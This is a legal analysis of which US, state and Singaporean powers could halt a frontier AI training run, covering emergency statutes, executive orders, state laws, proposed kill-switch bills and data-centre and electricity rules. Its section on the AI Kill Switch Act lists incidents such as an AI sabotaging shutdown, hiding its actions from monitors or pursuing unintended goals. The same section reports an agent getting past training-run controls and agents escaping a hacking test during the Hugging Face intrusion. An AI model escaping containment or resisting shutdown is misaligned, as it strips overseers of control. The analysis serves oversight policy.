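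An allocation order could take effect quickly because the president can make the necessary findings himself. Wilfully disobeying it carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. These penalties are light for a frontier developer, although the threat of prison may deter executives more than the fine deters the company. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order. A cloud operator has good reason to comply, because the Act protects it from damages if obeying means breaking its contract with the developer.

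### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the DPA to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The reports had to cover training and its security, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

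The order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on, but Bullock and colleagues identify it as section 705, in Title VII. That section lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means as he considers necessary to administer the Act. Commerce was collecting reports by the end of January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies had to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model.

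Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. Republican officials and some industry groups objected that the Act was "about production… not restriction". Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. Their argument is a good defence of a demand for test results but a poor one of a halt, which would end production rather than make it safer.

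President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Section 705 remains in force for as long as Congress keeps extending the Act. A government could use it again to learn that a run exists, but a company that hands over every required record can carry on training.

### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

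According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth was probably threatening to invoke Title I, which would have been a far more coercive use of the Act than Biden's reporting order. Rozenshtein says the Pentagon might have demanded either the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions or a version that Anthropic had retrained to remove restrictions built into the model.

If the government demanded the existing model, it could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the president force a company to produce something it doesn't normally make. Forced retraining might also breach the First Amendment by compelling the company to express values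 it rejects.

A halt order avoids both difficulties, because the developer would not have to make or express anything. But the government would lose its best argument, that Title I exists to make companies deliver. The Pentagon can point to a contract to perform when it wants Claude, but it has no product or service to order when it wants a training run stopped, so it would have to rely on the allocation power.

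The Pentagon turned to the supply-chain-risk designation instead, and no court decided what Title I would have allowed. The threat may still have had some value. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that having a potential power available can be enough to get a result through consultation.

If several developers gave in to such pressure and agreed to pause together, they would risk violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Section 708 of the DPA lets the president approve voluntary agreements for the national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest using it for agreements to pause or to limit how fast training runs grow. Section 708 does not expire, but it cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign.

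### IEEPA and the need for a foreign interest

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can declare the emergency and issue an order under it on the same day. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades.

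The president may then "prevent or prohibit" a long list of activities, including the use, transfer and import of property. These words suit a halt order far better than the DPA's do. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and the president may use the power only to deal with the threat he declared.

A purely domestic run fails both requirements. If an American company trains a model with American money, on chips it owns in Ohio, no foreigner has an interest in the property that the order would affect. If officials fear that the model will escape the company's control, the threat does not come from abroad either. Foreign spies trying to steal the weights would be a foreign threat, but the order would still fail without a foreign interest in the property.

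Most large developers have some foreign connection, and its legal form matters more than its size. A foreign fund that owns 3% of a developer has an interest in those shares, so the president could block them, but the fund does not own the developer's chips or weights. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions under IEEPA, defines an "interest" very broadly, but it automatically treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned persons own at least half of the company. Stopping a run because of a 3% stake would go well beyond that practice.

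A foreign investment could also trigger a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency body that examines foreign takeovers and some smaller investments. The president can suspend or prohibit a transaction that threatens national security, and this power is in one of the DPA sections that do not expire. But the power covers only the transaction, so the developer can continue the run once the investor has withdrawn.

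Foreign customers provide a stronger basis for an IEEPA order when the training run is for them. If a foreign company rents chips in Virginia to train its own model, the company has an interest in the rental contract, so an order could forbid the data center operator to serve it. In January 2021 President Trump used IEEPA to direct the Commerce Department to write rules allowing it to bar certain foreigners from American cloud services. An American developer's foreign subscribers provide a much weaker basis, because they have no rights in a model still in training.

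Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, but foreign manufacture alone does not create a foreign interest in them, because the manufacturer keeps no interest once the buyer has paid. If a foreign company leases the chips to the developer, or a foreign bank holds them as security for a loan, the president could argue that he may prohibit their use. Even then, the foreign interest would not make the risk of a domestic accident a threat from abroad. An order against new chip imports would be easier to justify but would mostly affect later runs.

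IEEPA also gives the president no power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. If weights or training data qualify, the exception could limit an order that stopped a developer from sending weights abroad or receiving data from another country. It would do little to limit an order against computation inside one American data centre, because that involves no import or export.

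### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Court held that this power does not include taxing imports. The Act's list of powers includes neither tariffs nor duties, and no earlier president had used the Act to impose any.

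A halt order would rest on different language in IEEPA, the powers to prevent and prohibit, which the ruling left intact. Justice Kavanaugh complained in dissent that the president could now block imports completely but could not charge a small tariff on them. The ruling would be little obstacle to an order against a foreign company training a model in Virginia. But it shows that the Court will hold a president to IEEPA's words in a declared emergency, including the words about foreign property, which protect a domestic run.

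Chief Justice Roberts gave a second reason for the result, the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts do not read vague or general words in a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. They are especially suspicious when the executive claims a new power under an old law. In 2022, the Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

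Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the chief justice on this point. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, and the three dissenters thought the doctrine did not apply to a statute about foreign affairs. Rozenshtein writes that the Court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but a majority did not adopt that reasoning. A developer challenging a halt could count on three justices to take the doctrine seriously, but would probably need at least two more to find that the statute did not cover the order.

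How the doctrine applied would depend on how broad a power the government claimed. Moving one data centre's chips to grid defence for ninety days would cost the developer a great deal, but it would resemble what the government did under the DPA in the 1950s. As Rozenshtein points out, Congress openly wrote the Act to let the president direct parts of the economy. The dissenters' exception for foreign affairs would be harder to apply to a DPA order, because the Act deals mainly with domestic industry.

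An order that banned every run above a certain size would be much more vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. It would base a national licensing system for AI on the word "allocate" in a statute that Congress passed before AI was a field of research. The government could seriously argue that Congress chose broad language for emergencies such as a dangerous enough model, but three justices have already declined to set the doctrine aside for emergency powers.

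### The other candidates

The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum covers several powers that have little to do with emergencies. Bullock and colleagues judged how likely the government was to use each power to track or license AI. The verdicts below concern only whether the government could use each power to stop a training run.

| Power | How it might affect a run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | An agency could make a pause a condition of payment | Useful pressure, but the developer can give up the money |
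| Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers | The commission could seek an order against unfair or deceptive practices, and has made companies delete models built on wrongly obtained data | Possible where a developer has misled or injured consumers; too slow for most runs |
| Atomic Energy Act | The government could seek an injunction to prevent disclosure of secret nuclear weapons data | Only for a model that contains or produces such data |
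| Copyright law | A court could forbid training on copied works | Mainly a remedy for copyright owners, not a government power |
| Antitrust law | The government could challenge a harmful agreement or merger | Almost no use against one company's training |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Prosecutors could charge people who knowingly help to make such weapons | Only for a developer that knowingly helps |
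| Federal Select Agent Program | Officials could restrict access to dangerous pathogens and toxins | No power over computation |

The memorandum also lists an emergency power in the Communications Act of 1934, 47 U.S.C. § 606(c). After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Bullock and colleagues note that the devices might include computers and servers, though they think the government is unlikely to use the power. AI chips emit such radiation, but a rack of them is not suitable as a navigational aid at that range, so section 606(c) offers almost no basis for a halt.

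Section 606(d) lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a state or threat of war. He might be able to do so now, since the United States has been at war in Iran this year. A lawyer could argue that the fibre-optic links into a data centre are such a facility. Closing them would stop a run spread across several sites, but a run inside one building could continue as long as its data was on site. Closing the links might still help in that case if the fear was that the model would reach the internet.

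## Voluntary review, state laws and the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

Congress wrote the emergency statutes long before frontier models existed. The White House and several states have since adopted rules for frontier AI itself, but none of these rules requires a licence for training or lets an official suspend it. One bill now in Congress would expressly let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, and another, the AI Kill Switch Act, might cover some training runs.

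### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony for an earlier draft, according to The Washington Times (2026). The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to build a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

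The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.

Through this review, officials could learn that a model is dangerous before its release, but they gain no power to stop its training. The 30 days are counted back from a release date that the developer chooses, and the developer can keep adjusting the weights while the government tests a copy. Officials would need another law to act on troubling results.

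Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which covers training as well as release. But it doesn't forbid agencies to use powers they have under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose an export licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

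### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. When he wrote in October, the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is a good case for the label. A developer might well treat the review as compulsory after the June letter to Anthropic and Kessler's July warning to companies that stayed out.

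A review system of this kind controls the release of models, not their training. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026. Whatever part the government played in that decision, a staggered release only makes some customers wait for a model the company has already trained, and OpenAI could train others in the meantime. Officials could privately ask for a pause in training in exchange for a smooth review, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't rule out that it mentions such a pause. Even so, a developer could refuse without breaking any law.

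President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though the president called it "morally binding". An auditor might discover a dangerous run and a board committee might stop it, but the company would still make the decision. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but that would take far longer than most training runs.

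### What a state attorney general can ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company can fall under it before releasing anything. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

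If a developer's framework promised a pause once a model reached a certain level of capability, continuing the training run would violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework. SB 53 provides only a penalty for this, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. An injunction requiring the developer to keep its promise would directly halt the run. No court has ruled on that argument. The developer could also remove the promise, because SB 53 lets it change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, so a state that relied on such promises might have none to enforce.

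SB 813, another California proposal, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, as introduced in 2025. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury claims. A developer that lost its certification would have lost that defence but could have continued training.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the stricter text that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers only from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, not from training it. The state's attorney general has a general power to seek an injunction against a business that persistently breaks the law, but if a document were missing or a report late, a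 court would most naturally order the developer to publish the document or file the report.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three states' frontier laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The governor had not signed it when the firm wrote in June, but in July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed SB 315 among existing state statutes. An auditor who found a developer breaking its own framework during a training run could give the state valuable evidence, but a court order enforcing the audit duty would require only the audit and would not stop the run.

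### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, these state statutes but has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order assigned a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose rules count as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

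The administration has had more success opposing state bills before they become law. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by a Republican state legislator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. It dealt with safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, and would not have given the state power over training.

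### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the Hugging Face intrusion and the Commerce Department's "awkward" resort to export law against Anthropic.

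The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems and report incidents within 15 days.

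Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
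- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An event during red-teaming "or other structured testing" does not count.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. It may require the company to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company must also preserve the weights and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

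A company has 48 hours after the secretary issues an order to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the petition is pending. The secretary has five days to decide, and if the secretary doesn't respond, the petition is denied. A company that petitions at the deadline would therefore have its answer within seven days of the order. It can also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending the order, but it doesn't make the order expire, so a halt could last indefinitely without any new finding.

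Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, though the department must first offer the company a hearing. At that rate, a developer with six weeks left in a training run could finish it for at most $840 million in penalties. A company that expected the model to earn several billion dollars might be tempted to keep training. The department could then refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

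### Applying the bill to an unreleased model

Suppose a company sells a popular AI model and is training its successor. Training has used $300 million worth of computing power so far, and nobody outside the company has access to the new model.

The company would argue that the bill covers only systems available to third parties. But that condition appears in the definition of a covered company, and the definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost. The department could therefore argue that the company is covered because of the model it sells, and that the secretary may give it orders about any of its systems that cost enough to develop. The company's best reply is that the bill's phrase "such technology" ties the two definitions together, so that a company is covered only for the system it sells. The sponsors' announcement supports the company, because it describes the bill's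 target as incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue".

The revenue test makes the company's reading hard to accept in full. If every model had to qualify separately, Fable 5, released in June 2026, could not qualify before 2027 because it earned nothing in 2025, even though the sponsors named it as a reason for the bill. It makes more sense to apply the test to a company's total revenue from its AI systems. On either reading, a developer that has never released a product is outside the definition.

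The bill's emergency power also requires an incident, which limits it further. A model in pre-training predicts text and takes no actions in the world, so it is hard to see how it could cause a covered incident. The secretary could not act on evidence that the finished model would be dangerous, however strong that evidence was. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in describing the shutdown capabilities that the department should consider requiring, not in the emergency power.

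Reinforcement learning is different because the model may be using tools. When an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a training run in September and questioned an outside chatbot, the department could have called it a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI could have answered that the run was a form of structured testing, because it involved giving the model tasks and grading the results. That argument seems weak, since the run was meant to change the model, not to examine it.

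The Hugging Face intrusion fits less easily because it began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case. The department could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that an evaluation remains structured testing even when its containment fails.

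It is unclear whether the secretary could forbid further training, even after a covered incident. The four listed actions concern running a system or giving people access to it. An order to stop inference would stop reinforcement learning, but pre-training could continue.

The government could argue that the list is not exhaustive, since the order "may include" those actions, and that the bill also mentions throttling a system's "compute allocation" as something a company might need to be able to do. It could add that stopping training is a proportionate response if a model escapes during training. But courts often interpret general words in light of the examples beside them, and the bill calls its scheme a "deployment-corrections framework". The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding training to the list.

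The secretary could also close part of the gap by regulation. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. A rule might cover developers that have no product on the market. It could not remove the need for an incident, because the department's power to update does not extend to the definition of an incident.

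After a serious escape, the AI Kill Switch Act would therefore probably allow an order to stop reinforcement learning at a company with a large commercial business, but it would provide almost no authority to stop pre-training.

### The FRONTIER Act

A second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day as Lieu's bill. The three terms correspond to training, public access and staff use, which most existing law does not distinguish.

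The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the government could act before harm occurred. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to create certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Imminent means "present or impending", and much would depend on how "impending" is interpreted. A developer could argue that nothing is impending while its model is eight weeks from completion, and the secretary could answer that the model might escape before then.

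The secretary may first issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

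The developer can request a hearing within ten days of receiving the provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. No court may suspend the provisional order in the meantime, except on a constitutional claim. A training run could therefore be halted for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified stopping it. That would make the halt reliable but leave the developer little protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. Once the order is final, the federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

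To prevent the run from continuing elsewhere, an order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped it to continue, which could include a cloud operator. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would continue to apply to the model after any change to its weights, so the developer could not avoid it by training a checkpoint a little further and calling the result a new model. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for ten years.

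The bill's weak point is its definition of a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the model does not meet that definition until the run is a fifth complete. A developer might also argue that no model "was trained" until its training ends. That reading would leave little use for the power to suspend development, and it is hard to reconcile with another definition, under which a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Later stages are less of a problem because the count includes the computing power already used on the model that the developer is modifying.

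The FRONTIER Act would also remove existing powers by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer use the Defense Production Act or an export-control letter for that purpose. If Congress passed both this bill and Lieu's without changes, Lieu's could not be used in such cases either, because the FRONTIER Act excludes any other law that does not expressly refer to its emergency section.

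The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state rule requiring approval before training would also be barred, because the bill treats such approvals as part of auditing. The ban does not list state powers to halt a training run in an emergency, though a developer could still argue that such a power conflicted with the federal scheme.

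### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and any that Congress does not pass before 3 January will lapse. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wants a vote before the session ends. In January he will join the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it lapses.

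*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. She has published a summary but not the full text, and none of the reported changes concerns the power to suspend development.

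Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader halt. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Congress would impose the pause, so no official would have to find that a particular run was dangerous. The bill would stop careful and careless developers alike, which is one reason it is less likely to pass than an emergency power.

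Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues count 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. If every member voted and all Democrats supported a law to halt training runs, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

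## Data-centre licences and electricity orders

A government that cannot regulate AI training directly may still have power over the data centre used for it. A large data centre needs permission to build, a grid connection or its own generators, air permits for those generators and, in some countries, an operating licence. An authority that withdraws one of these or cuts the electricity can halt a training run without showing that any AI law applies.

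Legislators created these powers to prevent blackouts, limit pollution and share out scarce electricity and water. None was a response to dangerous AI, unlike the British proposal to let ministers shut down data centres. Officials can usually use them when there is a power shortage or a permit violation, so an official who wants to stop a training run because the model seems dangerous has to find one of those grounds or falsely claim one.

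### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the applicants. Large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of applicants.

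KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres. Jacobs points out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the pause did not apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to projects that bring their own power. On 21 September Abbott partly closed this gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits for data-centre projects. He set no end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The commission resumed normal reviews on 16 November, although ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until 10 December.

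Abbott was withholding new approvals, so sites already operating could continue. Oracle's campus in Abilene, which supplies computing power to OpenAI, is an example. Oracle said in September that it had received six of the eight buildings there. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the last two came online around 1 November, while both pauses were in place. Oracle has not confirmed that date. At most, a pause like Abbott's could deny a developer the building it wanted for its next run.

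### Moratoria and sites already running

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised to block all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes new protections. She does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* in the newsletter Energy News Beat. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, agrees that a governor cannot freeze a project halfway through construction (La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*). If they are right, a governor could hardly use a moratorium to close a finished data centre.

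Other moratoria have the same limit. New York halted new large data centres for a year in July 2026, and Thailand froze approvals for new projects. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, and lawmakers are considering a moratorium of perhaps 18 months. A handful of Democrats there want to ban data centres outright, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A ban would stop a training run only if it covered existing data centres, whose owners would then probably demand compensation.

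### Cutting off large customers in Texas

A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), gives the grid operator some control over sites that are already operating. Its connection standards apply to customers that request a new or expanded connection of more than 75 megawatts at a single site, and the Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold.

The stronger power applies during "firm load shed", when ERCOT has utilities disconnect customers because supply cannot meet demand. Utilities must be able to cut off customers that connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except for critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. They must install any equipment this requires before connecting the customer. The provision does not contain the 75-megawatt threshold that Utility Dive reports, and the law firm Butler Snow reads it as covering all non-critical loads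 at that voltage (*Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*). A frontier training site would be large enough on either reading, but the provision would not cover a site that connected before 2026.

ERCOT can act somewhat earlier against large customers that are subject to the new connection standards and have back-up generators able to meet at least half of their demand. Once it has used nearly all the reserves available on the market, it can have the utility require such a customer to start its generators or cut its consumption. The wording seems to let the customer choose, so a training run could continue on diesel. SB 6 also creates a voluntary service that pays large customers to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

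Suppose officials fear a training run at a 300-megawatt Texas data centre that connected in March 2026. ERCOT would have no legal basis for cutting the site off on a mild October day, when the state has power to spare. During a shortage, such as in an August heatwave, the utility could disconnect it within minutes and without a hearing. But SB 6 provides no grounds for keeping the site disconnected after the shortage ends. The developer could then resume from its last checkpoint, having lost a few hours or, in a severe winter storm, a few days.

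### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order, without notice or a hearing, temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The secretary can use this power during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating equipment, or "other causes".

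Those verbs all concern supplying power. In 2025 the Energy Department used the section to keep old coal plants open, and in January 2026 it authorised ERCOT to call on back-up generators at data centres during a winter storm. A data centre that switches to its own generators frees electricity for others but does not have to stop computing.

The secretary could still cut off power to a training run by ordering the electricity sent elsewhere. If a data centre takes 300 megawatts from the gas plant next door, an order could require the plant to deliver its output to the public grid during a shortage. The data centre would then lose power unless it had another source.

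The phrase "other causes" might cover an emergency that a model had created by attacking the grid. The secretary could argue that diverting electricity from the model's data centre would help end the attack. But the order would have to direct the electricity somewhere useful, because section 202(c) does not authorise the secretary simply to forbid its delivery to a customer. If the grid did not need the extra 300 megawatts, the order would be hard to defend as anything other than a shutdown.

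A section 202(c) order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it, and the department has repeatedly renewed its orders for coal plants. A developer would have to ask the department to reconsider an order before challenging it in a federal appeals court. Such an order is therefore more durable than a disconnection under SB 6, as long as the electricity emergency continues.

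### Air permits for on-site turbines

Some developers avoid the grid by installing gas turbines beside their data centres. An environmental agency can refuse a permit for these turbines, limit their emissions or take action against an operator that breaks the limits. If the site has no other power supply, an order to switch off the turbines would stop the training run.

Agencies usually enforce permit requirements too slowly to stop a training run. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Environmental groups argued that xAI had needed a permit from the start, while the company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The dispute did not stop xAI from training models there.

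The Texas pause shows that even stopping new permits can be hard. Within days of Abbott's September letter, the environmental commission mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres, according to a campaign groups' report cited by Kern. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. The two groups behind the report also found that some construction permits were still going through. The commission said it had suspended those permits, and it closed its automated filing system so that staff could review applications on paper (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

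The federal Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency a quicker power. If pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment, and a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue an order that takes effect at once. The order lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the agency goes to court. But the danger has to come from the pollution, such as a turbine's exhaust, so the danger of a model trained with the turbine's electricity would not be grounds for an order.

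### Singapore's licences

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The law requires two kinds of licence, both from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

Singapore's licence for major digital infrastructure applies to data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts. It also applies to cloud providers that have earned an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. In the July draft, the 10-megawatt rule covered only sites that serve outside customers (Rajah & Tann Asia's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill*). A separate data-centre licence applies from 3 megawatts and includes sites that a company runs for its own use. A developer training in its own building would therefore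 need the data-centre licence but probably not the major-infrastructure licence.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) provides five powers that might interrupt a training run. The minister decides when it takes effect, and officials were still working out the detailed rules when it passed.

| Power | Trigger | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change a licence condition | None specified | After at least 28 days for objections; at once for a data-centre licence if something serious harms the integrity of the site's operation |
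| Issue a written direction | A need to enforce the rules on security, resilience, energy or water, or to administer the licences | At once, if IMDA considers notice impracticable or undesirable |
| Lower the electrical load allowed under a data-centre licence | A case not grave enough for suspension | Once the operator has had a chance to be heard |
| Suspend a licence for up to a year, or revoke it | Sufficiently grave cause, such as a broken condition or the public interest | 14 days after IMDA serves the order |
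| Issue an emergency certificate (minister only) | A serious and imminent threat to Singapore, arising from a threat to the continuity of a major service | At once |

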